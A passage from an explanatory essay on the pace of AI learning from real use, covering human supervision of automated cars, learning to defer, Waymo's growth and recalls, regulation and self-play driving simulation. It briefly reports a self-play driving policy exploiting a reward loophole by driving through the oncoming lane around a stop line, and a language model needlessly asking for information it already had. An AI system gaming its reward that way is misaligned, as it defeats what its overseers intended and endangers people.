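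In the first experiment, with 336 other students, those who had AI help while reading the scans, but not during training, were more accurate overall than students with no help (75% compared with 68%). They raised fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers they caught fell by nine percentage points. When the AI was wrong, they disagreed with it only about two-thirds of the time. Training with the AI beforehand prevented this drop in cancers caught, but it didn't make students better at rejecting wrong advice.

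These results don't contradict the colonoscopy study. A beginner can learn a lot from a system that is right 83% of the time, as this one was, while an experienced doctor has more skill to lose. The students also had to weigh the AI's estimate against what they could see in the scan, whereas a doctor whose software highlights every suspicious patch may gradually stop searching. He and colleagues also think that the mental effort of weighing the evidence is probably necessary for learning. They tested the students on only one set of scans, so nobody knows whether the gains would last through a year of routine use.

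### Keeping supervisors engaged

After the Tempe crash, Uber added a camera that tracked the operator's eyes. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager. Uber also put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The NTSB gives no measurements of whether operators became more attentive after these changes. It concluded only that the second operator and the monitoring begin to address the problem.

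The timeline of the crash allows a rough test of whether the camera would have helped. The operator's last glance began six seconds before impact, so a chime after three seconds would have come three seconds before impact. To stop in time, she would have had to brake fully about two seconds before impact, leaving one second to look up, see the pedestrian and react, which is barely enough. The earlier chimes would probably have helped more, because seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, and she would have known that her manager was getting reports.

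Shorter shifts look less promising. The operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators ruled out fatigue. If attention starts to decline after half an hour, as in Mackworth's experiment, a four-hour limit is far too long to prevent that decline. Limits on hours are still sensible for avoiding exhaustion.

A second supervisor, like a second doctor, helps only by catching errors that the first misses. If each notices 70% of errors independently, together they notice 91%. To estimate how much shared errors matter, He and colleagues simulated groups of three students who decided by majority vote. Groups without AI help got 82% right, compared with the 87% expected if the students' errors had been independent. Groups who had practised with AI got 93% right, compared with an expected 96%. Two people in the same car watch the same road and can distract each other, so their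 lapses may well be more closely linked than the students' errors.

Another remedy is to plant errors and see whether the supervisor catches them. Airports do this with their security screeners, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. Planting errors gives supervisors more to find, and it also helps measure how reliably their silence indicates that nothing is wrong. If a supervisor catches 45 of 60 planted errors, they probably catch about three-quarters of similar real ones, so there is roughly one missed error for every three corrections. This would suit AI-written medical notes, as long as the software reliably removed the planted errors before anyone used the notes. It is much harder in a car, because a realistic planted error on a public road is dangerous. A company could test its safety drivers in a simulator, but they would know they were in one.

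The most ambitious remedy is to stop asking people to watch all the time. This is the aim of *learning to defer*, the approach that Ghoummaid and Shalit applied to treatment decisions. MIT News' *An automated health care system that understands when to step in* describes a version that Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag presented in 2020. One part of the system makes predictions, and another, the rejector, decides whether to use the prediction or ask the expert. In its simplest form, the ideal rule is to defer when

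P(system is wrong) > P(expert is wrong) + c

where both probabilities are for the case at hand and c is the cost of the expert's time, measured on the same scale. If the system has a 20% chance of being wrong, the expert has a 10% chance and c is 5 points, the system should ask. If the expert is tired and has an 18% chance of being wrong, it should not.

On chest X-rays, the system and the expert together detected an enlarged heart better than either did alone. But the experts were computer programs with adjustable skill and availability, and the researchers had not yet tested the method with real doctors, who can get bored or start to trust the system too much. A real doctor's error rate could also change once the system passes on only the hardest cases, which would leave the rejector with outdated estimates.

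Deferral removes the worst of the vigilance problem, because people are much better at answering a question than at waiting 333 hours for something to go wrong. But the system, like a robot that requests help, has to detect that it needs help early enough for a person to respond. The car in Tempe detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so even an immediate request would have been too late.

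Current language models don't seem to judge reliably when to decide, ask for more information or defer to a person. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 50 synthetic medical cases, each at four stages of completeness, for a total of 200 situations. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 situations, at least two models chose different actions. One model, Qwen, still asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all of it.

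The researchers also compared Qwen's decisions with those it made when it could only diagnose or abstain. Under that restriction, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask for information, correct diagnoses fell to 78 and wrong ones only to 30. The extra option prevented 14 of the original errors, but new ones appeared in other cases, and 43 correct diagnoses were lost. No clinicians took part, so the study can't show how well they would have handled the cases Qwen handed over. On these figures, they would have had a lot of extra work, much of it on cases the model could already diagnose correctly.

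## How harm, delay and supervision limit the pace

Outcomes, corrections and requests for help all come from using or testing a system. To get more of them, a developer usually has to put the system to wider use, which is dangerous while it still makes serious mistakes.

### The deployment loop

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the development of self-driving cars as a feedback loop. A company lets its cars drive in conditions they can handle and uses the data to improve the software. The cars can then drive in more realistic conditions, which produce better data. AlphaZero learned chess through the same kind of loop by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that driving took over two decades, and chess a few hours, because safety limited how much developers could scale up driving from one round to the next. AlphaZero's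 bad early games harmed no one, but putting thousands of cars on city streets with software that unskilled would be dangerous.

Robotics has a more severe version of the same problem. Hoque calls it a catch-22, because robots need large datasets from widespread deployment to become reliable, but they aren't reliable enough to deploy widely. This wasn't a problem for language models because the internet already contained an enormous amount of text, whereas robot control data is scarce. Hoque proposes *supervised autonomy*, in which a company deploys imperfect robots straight away and a person takes over when a robot can't handle a situation. He thinks this is the key to the recent growth of self-driving cars and warehouse robots.

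The comparison with AlphaZero probably overstates the delay that safety caused, so two decades is better read as an upper limit. Neural networks became good at recognising objects in images only around 2012, so for much of those two decades a driving company would have struggled even if crashes had been harmless. The few hours quoted for AlphaZero also cover only its final training run, not the decades of research on computer chess.

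### A limit on serious failures

A simple model shows how a limit on harm would slow the loop. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any real company. Suppose that a developer will accept an average of at most H serious failures in each round of deployment, and that the system currently has r serious failures per mile. The round can then cover at most

miles per round = H / r

A safer system can drive further, but it also fails less often per mile, so each round produces at most about H serious failures to learn from.

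Suppose H is 2 and the developer learns enough in each round to halve the failure rate. The system starts with one serious failure per million miles and has to reach one per 100 million.

| Round | Miles per serious failure | Miles allowed | Total miles so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| 2 | 2 million | 4 million | 6 million |
| 3 | 4 million | 8 million | 14 million |
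| 4 | 8 million | 16 million | 30 million |
| 5 | 16 million | 32 million | 62 million |
| 6 | 32 million | 64 million | 126 million |
| 7 | 64 million | 128 million | 254 million |

After seven rounds, the rate of serious failures is one per 128 million miles, which beats the target. By then the system has driven 254 million miles, half of them in the last round, and has had about 14 serious failures.

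The model gives a more exact version of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which is that exposure can grow only as fast as the failure rate falls. But it doesn't determine how many years that growth takes. Suppose each car drives 1,000 miles a week. A fixed fleet of 1,000 cars would need almost five years to finish all seven rounds. If the company doubled its fleet after each round, the driving would take 14 weeks, and most of the delay would come from the engineering between rounds. Exposure can therefore grow very fast under a limit on harm, as long as the system keeps improving.

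The result depends heavily on how much the developer learns in each round:

| Fall in failure rate per round | Rounds needed | Total miles | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 1.8 billion | 88 |
| 50% | 7 | 254 million | 14 |
| 90% | 2 | 22 million | 4 |

Two crashes might easily teach a developer too little to halve the crash rate. Near misses, corrections and careful investigation add lessons without adding serious failures. This is the main reason the model is too pessimistic as a limit on all learning, since it limits only what a developer can learn from serious failures.

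The model is also too optimistic because it treats the current failure rate as known to the developer. Suppose an update halves the rate from one per million miles to one per two million, and the system then drives the four million miles of round 2. It would have four serious failures on average at the old rate and two at the new one. Only a round with no failures would rule out the old rate with 95% confidence, and the improved system would have such a round just 14% of the time. So the developer usually has to start round 3 without statistical proof that the update worked. If it didn't work, the system will have about eight serious failures in round 3 instead of two.

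### Who sets the limit

No one writes H down as a number, and it can fall suddenly. For Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, one serious crash and the way the company handled the aftermath were enough to lower H. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

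The public may also judge a company by its total number of crashes rather than by its crash rate. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's robotaxis tripled in the county last year, although most were minor and the company's crash rate per mile has fallen every year since 2023. In the model, total crashes rise whenever mileage grows faster than the crash rate falls.

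Total collisions can fall while a fleet grows. Waymo had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the previous quarter, even though it drove 18% more miles, according to state figures reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). These figures count any contact, however slight, so they don't show that serious crashes fell by as much.

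### Waiting for outcomes

Delay would limit the pace of learning even if mistakes did no harm. Suppose a hospital network wants to learn which patients with a suspicious lung scan need surgery, and it takes five years to find out whether each decision was right. If the network waits for the results of one policy before improving it, it can test only two versions in a decade.

Adding patients would make each round more informative but no shorter. The network could also test 50 policies at once or start a new group of patients every year. None of this helps much with learning in sequence, because a policy that starts in year 2 can't be based on results that arrive in year 5. Five overlapping groups give five sequences, each still two rounds long. If recruiting patients takes another year, each round takes six years instead of five, and the second won't finish within the decade.

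If each round halved the error rate, two rounds would reduce it from 12% to 3%. The AI Clinician's main outcome, 90-day survival, would allow 40 rounds in the same decade. Even if each round cut errors by only 5%, the rate would fall from 12% to about 1.5%. A learner can therefore improve more through many small improvements than through two large ones, provided it can detect the small ones.

Long delays also make lessons out of date. By the time a hospital has five-year results for one version of a system, it may have replaced the software, the scanners and the operation itself.

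The usual remedy for slow outcomes is a surrogate measure, such as whether a tumour has grown after six months, which would allow 20 rounds of learning in a decade. But a surrogate can improve while the real outcome gets worse. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths. A learner that relied on heartbeat readings would have quickly learned to prescribe them.

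Human corrections remove the need to wait for outcomes, but only for some errors. A radiologist can point out a missed shadow on a scan today, but can't easily say whether a small, slow-growing tumour is worth removing.

### The cost of supervisors' time

Supervisors let a developer get around the harm limit to some extent. If a safety driver catches a share q of the failures before they do any damage, the fleet can drive

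H / (r × (1 − q))

miles in a round. With H at 2, one failure per million miles and a supervisor who catches 95% of them, the first round grows from 2 million miles to 40 million. It also produces 38 corrections in addition to the two serious failures. If the supervisor catches only 66%, the round shrinks to about 6 million miles, so the benefit depends very much on keeping supervisors engaged.

Supervision also costs money. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 30 mph, each supervised mile costs $1. A car that needs a correction every 100 miles therefore costs $100 in wages per correction, and this rises to $10,000 when the car needs one only every 10,000 miles. Waymo has had about one serious crash every 90 million miles, so observing one error that rare would cost about $90 million in wages. Putting a second person in each car, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, doubles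 these figures.

The 40 million supervised miles in the first round would cost $40 million, which a large company can afford. Supervising the 128 million miles of round 7 would cost $128 million and yield far fewer corrections per mile, and the supervisors' attention would probably fade. Constant supervision therefore stops being good value at about the time when only rare errors remain.

The same arithmetic applies when doctors check a system's diagnoses. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and takes six minutes to check a diagnosis, each check costs $15. If the system is wrong once in 100 cases, each correction costs $1,500, and if it is wrong once in 10,000 cases, each costs $150,000. Hospitals might pay for the checking anyway to protect patients, in which case the corrections add no cost. But a hospital that bought the system to save doctors' time will want to check less.

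Remote help on request costs far less than safety drivers. Hoque designed methods for fleets with at least ten robots per supervisor and tested them on over 100 simulated robots and four physical ones. According to Hubbard, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, while the cars drove 33.3 million miles. Assuming, as a guess, two minutes per request, the staff spent about 5,400 hours helping. At $30 an hour, that comes to $162,000, about a two-hundredth of what safety drivers would have cost under the same assumptions.

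These savings cover only situations in which the car requests help. The cars made 4.9 requests per 1,000 miles in each of the last two quarters, so there is no sign yet that the workload is shrinking relative to the driving. At that rate, ten times the driving will require ten times the remote work. The cars may still be learning despite the flat rate, since Waymo moved into new areas and went back to freeways over the same period.

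### Waymo's growth

Waymo's mileage gives some idea of how these limits work out in practice. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports that its cars passed one million miles with nobody behind the wheel in January 2023. Shahan (2025), in *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, gives the total for September 2025, and Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*, gives the one for that December. The June 2026 total comes from Waymo. If mileage grows from M₁ to M₂ in t months, the doubling time is

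t × ln 2 / ln(M₂/M₁)

| Date | Total driverless miles | Doubling time since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1 million | – |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 4.6 months |
| December 2025 | 171 million | 7.0 months |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 9.0 months |

Waymo's driverless mileage grew slowly at first and then very fast, so its early pace was a poor guide to its later growth. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took about 14 years to complete its first million driverless miles. By then it had driven tens of millions of miles on public roads, mostly with people on board to supervise, and tens of billions in simulation. It drove another 270 million driverless miles in less than three and a half years.

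The lengthening doubling times are weaker evidence of a limit than they appear, because a running total that starts near zero grows by a huge percentage at first and by smaller percentages later, even if the fleet drives further every month. Miles per quarter are more informative, and they show that growth had clearly slowed in the four cities that Waymo counted throughout. Its cars drove about 44 million miles there in the last quarter of 2025, 45 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 47 million in the second.

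One possible reason is that Waymo was sending cars to new cities, and its published mileage covers only five of the 15 cities that the Los Angeles Times counted by November 2026. Another is that it suspended freeway service in May. Demand may also have been a limit, because Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter carried no rider. But total mileage in the state was nearly double that of a year earlier, so the fleet had not reached a ceiling.

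Serious crashes probably don't explain the slowdown. Waymo has about 1.1 serious crashes per 100 million miles, so if it doubled its driving from 4 million to 8 million miles a week, it could expect only about two more a year. If a company will tolerate any serious crashes at all, a limit on them mainly restricts its driving early on, when the system is bad.

Waymo suspended its freeway rides over safety problems much less severe than a serious crash. It had begun offering them to customers in Phoenix at the end of 2025. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, some cars there drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and the company's own safety committee suspended highway driving in the city. Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026) reports that the suspension covered the whole country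 by 21 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, describes how the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes drove into one because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Service resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, almost ten weeks later, and was due to follow in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Miami. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* says that the company spent the break on software upgrades, simulation and testing, while the cars kept driving on ordinary streets. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) notes that the mishaps had not killed or injured anyone.

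Narayanan and Kapoor's claim therefore explains Waymo's slow start better than its growth since 2023. The limit seems to return on a smaller scale whenever a company extends its system to new conditions. Waymo could try freeways because it had a good record on city streets, but it still had to drive on freeways to find the faults that appeared there. This second round of learning took months instead of years, presumably because the cars could already do most of what freeway driving requires.

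### What a fleet can share

The best objection to the idea that learning has to be slow is that a fleet gains experience much faster than a human driver. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. Its cars drive 4 million miles a week, which is four or five lifetimes. The fleet can therefore meet a situation several times a week that most drivers meet once in their lives, and once engineers have fixed a mistake, every car can have the fix the same day.

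Sharing experience across a fleet shortens the wait for rare events, but it doesn't reduce the harm per mile. A system with one serious failure per million miles will have about ten in 10 million miles, whether one car drives them over several lifetimes or a fleet drives them within three weeks. If an outcome takes five years to appear, a bigger fleet doesn't shorten that wait.

Cars that share software also share its faults, whereas only some human drivers misjudge a hazard such as a flooded road. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles because they could slow down for a flooded road but fail to stop. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that, according to regulators, 100% of those vehicles had the defect.

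The recall also shows that copying a lesson to thousands of cars takes almost no time, but somebody has to work out the lesson first. On 20 April, Waymo changed the limits on where all these cars could drive, to keep them away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. It could do this in a day because the new limits only specified what to avoid. When the company suspended freeway service a month later, it was still working on a final remedy.

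Sharing data and lessons is much harder in medicine than in driving. Waymo owns its cars, sees all their data and controls their software, whereas hospitals keep separate records and treat different patients. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that privacy concerns and rules on health data limit learning in parallel, and that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. They expect that this learning may have to happen separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. For example, a sepsis model that one hospital has corrected to fit how it prescribes antibiotics might be wrong at another.

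### Rules on updating a system

Regulators can slow a system's learning by limiting where a company uses it or by reviewing changes to it. American rules for driverless cars rely mostly on limiting where the cars operate, and rules for medical AI rely more on reviewing changes.

In California, a driverless taxi company needs permits from two state agencies, one for the vehicles and one for carrying passengers. In August 2026, the state approved an expansion of Waymo's territory. Hubbard reports that the area in Waymo's filings grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18, though the company said it would expand gradually. Some San Diego officials have asked the state for more control over when and where the cars can operate. Each permit increases the amount of driving a company can learn from, so a six-month delay in granting one delays the additional data by six months.

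American regulators generally don't approve each new version of the driving software in advance. If a version has a safety defect, the company has to file a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update. This system lets companies improve their software quickly but relies on them to stop when something goes wrong. In the freeway case, eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes Waymo as saying that it restricted the service before deciding to file the recall.

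In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to software regulated as a medical device before the company can sell the new version. For the most common type of application, the agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. If each review took the full 90 days, a company that had to apply for every change could make at most about four successive changes a year, even if it prepared each application instantly.

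In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve changes to a medical device before the company makes them. The company submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release any update that follows it without applying again. For example, a plan for software that detects lung tumours might allow the company to retrain it on scans from new scanners, provided the updated version catches at least as many tumours on a fixed set of test scans. The company couldn't use the plan to start selling the software for a different disease.

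These plans remove the wait for paperwork, but the company still needs scans with reliable diagnoses as evidence, and those may take years to arrive. The plan also has to anticipate the changes, so it suits routine retraining much better than repairing an unexpected fault, such as a model learning to treat asthma as protective.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and have the system assessed before they sell it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the developer specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for some uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already covered. Those products included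 medical devices when the Act passed. According to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review, the EU has postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The postponement gives developers another 12 to 16 months before the duties apply, but Europe's separate rules for medical devices remain in force for medical AI. It is hard to say how much these rules slow learning overall. A careful company would test a new dosing policy before releasing it even if no law required this, so the rules add only the time they require beyond that testing.

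### Learning, proving and adopting

Claims about slow AI often mix up the time a system needs to learn a task, the time its developers need to prove that it is safe and the time others take to adopt it. In slides about the essay, Narayanan lists separate speed limits for inventing methods, developing products and spreading them.

Learning a task and proving that it has been learned safely can take very different amounts of time. The vehicle at Tianjin University learned to drive a campus route in under three hours, but nobody could have shown in three hours that it was safe. The time needed for proof also depends on the claim. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By the rule for clean records, a fleet that drove 14 million miles without a serious crash would show that it was safer than this. Waymo drives that far in less than four weeks. It can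 therefore prove that its cars are safer than human drivers decades before it can prove that an update made serious crashes 20% rarer.

Adoption can be slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the kind of neural network behind modern language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation. Other possible explanations include tight budgets and the fact that complex models often predict such things no better than simple ones.

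*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions but not much evidence about the technology they are adopting. This is a fair point about a finished product, since a hospital's taking ten years to buy a diagnostic system that already works shows nothing about how hard diagnosis was to learn. The objection is less convincing for a system that still has to learn from use, as automated driving did for most of its history, because slow adoption also slows the collection of data.

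Wide use of a system leads to learning only if somebody records the outcomes and checks them. Hospitals across the United States were using Epic's sepsis model before an independent test at Michigan showed how many cases it missed.

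## Can simulation, prior knowledge or automated supervisors replace real experience?

Developers can already train driving policies in simulators, start from general models with broad medical knowledge, and automate some of a supervisor's work. This is evidence against the fifth premise of the argument for slow learning, which is that nothing can replace supervised experience in the real world.

### Self-play on simulated roads

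AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and a driving policy can learn similarly if a simulator fills the road with copies of it. The best-known example is Apple's Gigaflow simulator, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*.

One neural network controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users and the layout of the road, but no camera images. It earns points for reaching a destination and keeping to the lane, and loses them for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The simulator gives each driver random weights for these rewards, because traffic would be too orderly if every driver had the same priorities. Some drive cautiously, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. No driver can detect another's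 weights, so the policy has to learn to handle unexpected behaviour.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km (about a billion miles), more than three times Waymo's driverless total. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs less than $8,000, at under $5 per million km. Safety drivers would cost about a billion dollars over the same distance, at the earlier estimate of $1 a mile.

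Cheap simulation also makes rare events less of a problem. Liu and Feng showed that ordinary driving mostly adds noise, and a developer who can simulate another million miles for $8 can discard most of it. Gigaflow discards up to 80% of its experience before learning from it, and keeps the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than the value function had predicted.

The policy still learns very slowly. In one test, blocked lanes forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. Cars in the farthest lane didn't merge reliably after about 3 million km of training, but they did after about 90 million km. A person learns this in a few lessons. Simulation makes the miles nearly free and the crashes harmless, but it doesn't help the policy learn more from each mile.

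Gigaflow's policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. One of these, Waymax, recreates traffic scenes that Waymo recorded. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, but the researchers judged only five of them avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated driver did something such as swerve into the policy's car, or the scene began with a collision already under way. The researchers were assessing their own system, but if they are even roughly right, most of the collisions were due to faults in the benchmark, which would make it a poor way to tell a good driver from an excellent one.

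In another test, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes. This comparison unfairly favors the policy, because every other road user in the test was a copy of it set to prioritize safety, while human drivers share the road with people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception. *Pictura* (2026), a later paper on self-play, points out that agents trained at this scale act on information that few, if any, on-board sensors can supply.

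### What a policy learns from copies of itself

A chess program can play in a strange style as long as it wins, but a driver also has to coordinate with other people. When two cars meet in a narrow street, they can both keep left or both keep right, as long as they do the same thing. In self-play, where a policy trains with copies of itself, the copies could settle on the wrong side for the country they will drive in. They could then drive together without crashing, but crash when they meet a human driver. *SPACeR* (2025) treats such differences from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

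In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to use Gigaflow's self-play approach for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. In 63 tests, a car on a side road met a car on the main road. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time, whereas a human driver in its place would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one test, so it had apparently learned to negotiate with copies of itself and ignore who had priority.

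The reward also had a loophole. The policy lost points for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the correct lane, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. On the main test in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the policy scored 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. But it had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's policy and had trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500, so the result doesn't rule out self-play for a real city.

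More training might not teach the policy to give way, though, because it was not rewarded for doing so. Sisask and colleagues would like to add such a reward. A person watching a video could usually tell whether a car has given way at a stop line, but the researchers have not found a general rule for deciding this.

A small amount of human driving can supply some of these conventions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a policy τ to copy recorded driving. They then trained a second policy π by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The quantity to minimise was

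L = L_RL + λ × average of D(τ‖π)

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's action probabilities are from τ's in the same situation. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The learner can therefore practise for decades of simulated time but is penalised for driving unlike a person.

The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new nine-second scenes, in which the other road users repeated the movements of real people:

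| Human driving data | Method | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | Self-play with human data | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | Self-play with human data | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 30 hours | Self-play with human data | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days | Imitation | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, the at-fault collision rate fell by two-thirds, to less than half that of an imitation system trained on 52 days of such data. This is strong evidence that simulated practice can replace most demonstrations. But the policy also left the road more often, so the combined rate of the two failures fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%. The 30 minutes also exclude the maps, starting positions and destinations used in training, which came from Waymo's recordings of real traffic.

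Self-play may not be essential. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled its own vehicle and up to ten others with one that controlled a single car in simulated traffic. Self-play gave no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates.

### How other people react

The other drivers in the test by Cornelisse and colleagues couldn't react to the car, because they only repeated recorded movements. This matters a great deal for a manoeuvre like the bad merge in the driving section. If a developer simulates that merge from a recording in which the car had waited, the van will hit the merging car every time, because it had no reason to brake in the recording. If the developer instead uses alert simulated drivers, the van will always brake and the merge will look harmless. The real merge fails about once in a thousand times, and a simulator will reproduce that rate only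 if its drivers are inattentive as often as real ones.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how simulated drivers react to an automated car. In each recorded scene, it gives the car a different but physically possible path, which was checked by hand. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, at least one collided with the car in 83% of the 2,636 scenes. The benchmark puts a traffic model in control of those vehicles and counts how many cause a collision, leave the road, drive the wrong way or move in ways that real vehicles can't.

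An older and more popular benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, does not detect this problem. It lets the traffic model also control the automated car, so the model can avoid a collision by moving either vehicle. The model scores well if its traffic looks like the recording, even if the model would not respond sensibly to an unexpected manoeuvre.

But a traffic model could get a perfect score on ReactSim-Bench by always reacting safely, and the bad merge would look safe in a simulator built on it. A developer also has to know how often real drivers fail to react. If the rate is one in a thousand, estimating it to within about 20% takes roughly 100 such failures, or about 100,000 observed merges. These observations are still real experience, but a fleet can collect much of it by watching other people drive, which is much safer than making dangerous merges itself.

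The rate may also differ from place to place. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, warns that local traffic culture can significantly change how drivers interact. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a way to adapt a policy by self-play on a map of the new city. This should teach the policy the city's junctions, but a map doesn't show how closely local drivers follow each other.

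Simulated traffic that reacts also seems to be slightly better for training. In *SimScale* (2025), two driving systems scored 44.4 and 46.7 after training with reacting traffic, compared with 43.7 and 45.6 with traffic that didn't react, even though the training with reacting traffic used fewer simulated examples.

### Measuring the reality gap

The *reality gap* is the difference between a simulated test and the same test in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead developers. A simulator that is easier than reality fails to reveal real faults, which gives developers false confidence. Faults in the simulator itself cause false alarms, and engineers waste time on problems that would never occur on a road.

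A policy trained in one simulator may not transfer even to another simulator. Sisask and colleagues found that their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA unless training included random variation in how strongly the car steered and accelerated.

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies and found that 94% included some measurement or validation, but only 61 used more than one of the four main kinds of measure: sensor readings, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. A good result on one kind of measure doesn't show that a simulator is accurate on the others. For example, a simulator may produce nearly perfect camera images and still wrongly predict whether the car would crash.

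The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same test in the simulator and on a test track, then compare the results. This works for common failures but is impractical for rare ones. If a manoeuvre passes in the simulator and is then performed 1,000 times on the track without a failure, its real failure rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, by the rule for clean records. Checking a simulator's prediction of one failure in a million would take about three million repetitions, and simulators are meant to avoid the need for testing on that scale.

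Developers can instead check each part of the simulation separately, such as how quickly the car stops on a wet road or how long other drivers take to brake. These events happen often, so measuring them takes far less driving. Developers must then assume that the parts combine in reality as they do in the simulator. Crash investigators make a similar assumption when they reconstruct an accident, and it often works well.

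### Waymo's world model

Some simulators now learn from data how the world looks and moves, instead of relying on rules that engineers write. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a *world model*, a neural network that generates what a car's cameras and lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) would detect as the car drives through a scene. Waymo's model can generate things its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, because it is built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos.

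Engineers can change the weather in a simulation by describing it in plain language, move other vehicles, or turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulated scene. They can also take a recorded trip in which the car gave way and simulate what would have happened if it had gone ahead, which the recording doesn't show. But the other driver's reaction is only the world model's prediction. If the model makes other drivers too willing to yield, the simulation will make going ahead look safer than it is.

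Waymo's announcement includes many videos but no measurements of how accurate the simulations are. Accuracy is hard to measure for the rarest scenes, such as a tornado, because there may be no real lidar record to compare with the generated one.

One of the videos showed furniture floating in a flooded street, yet Waymo had to recall its cars over flooded roads that spring. Waymo may never have simulated the combination of speed and water involved, so the recall doesn't show that the simulation was inaccurate. A simulator can produce almost any scene, but somebody has to think of the right one and decide what the car should do in it.

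Waymo's road record is still good evidence that cars can learn a lot from simulation, since its cars had almost no serious crashes to learn from. But they also learned from supervised driving on public roads, and the company's published results don't show how much each contributed.

### Knowledge from text and video

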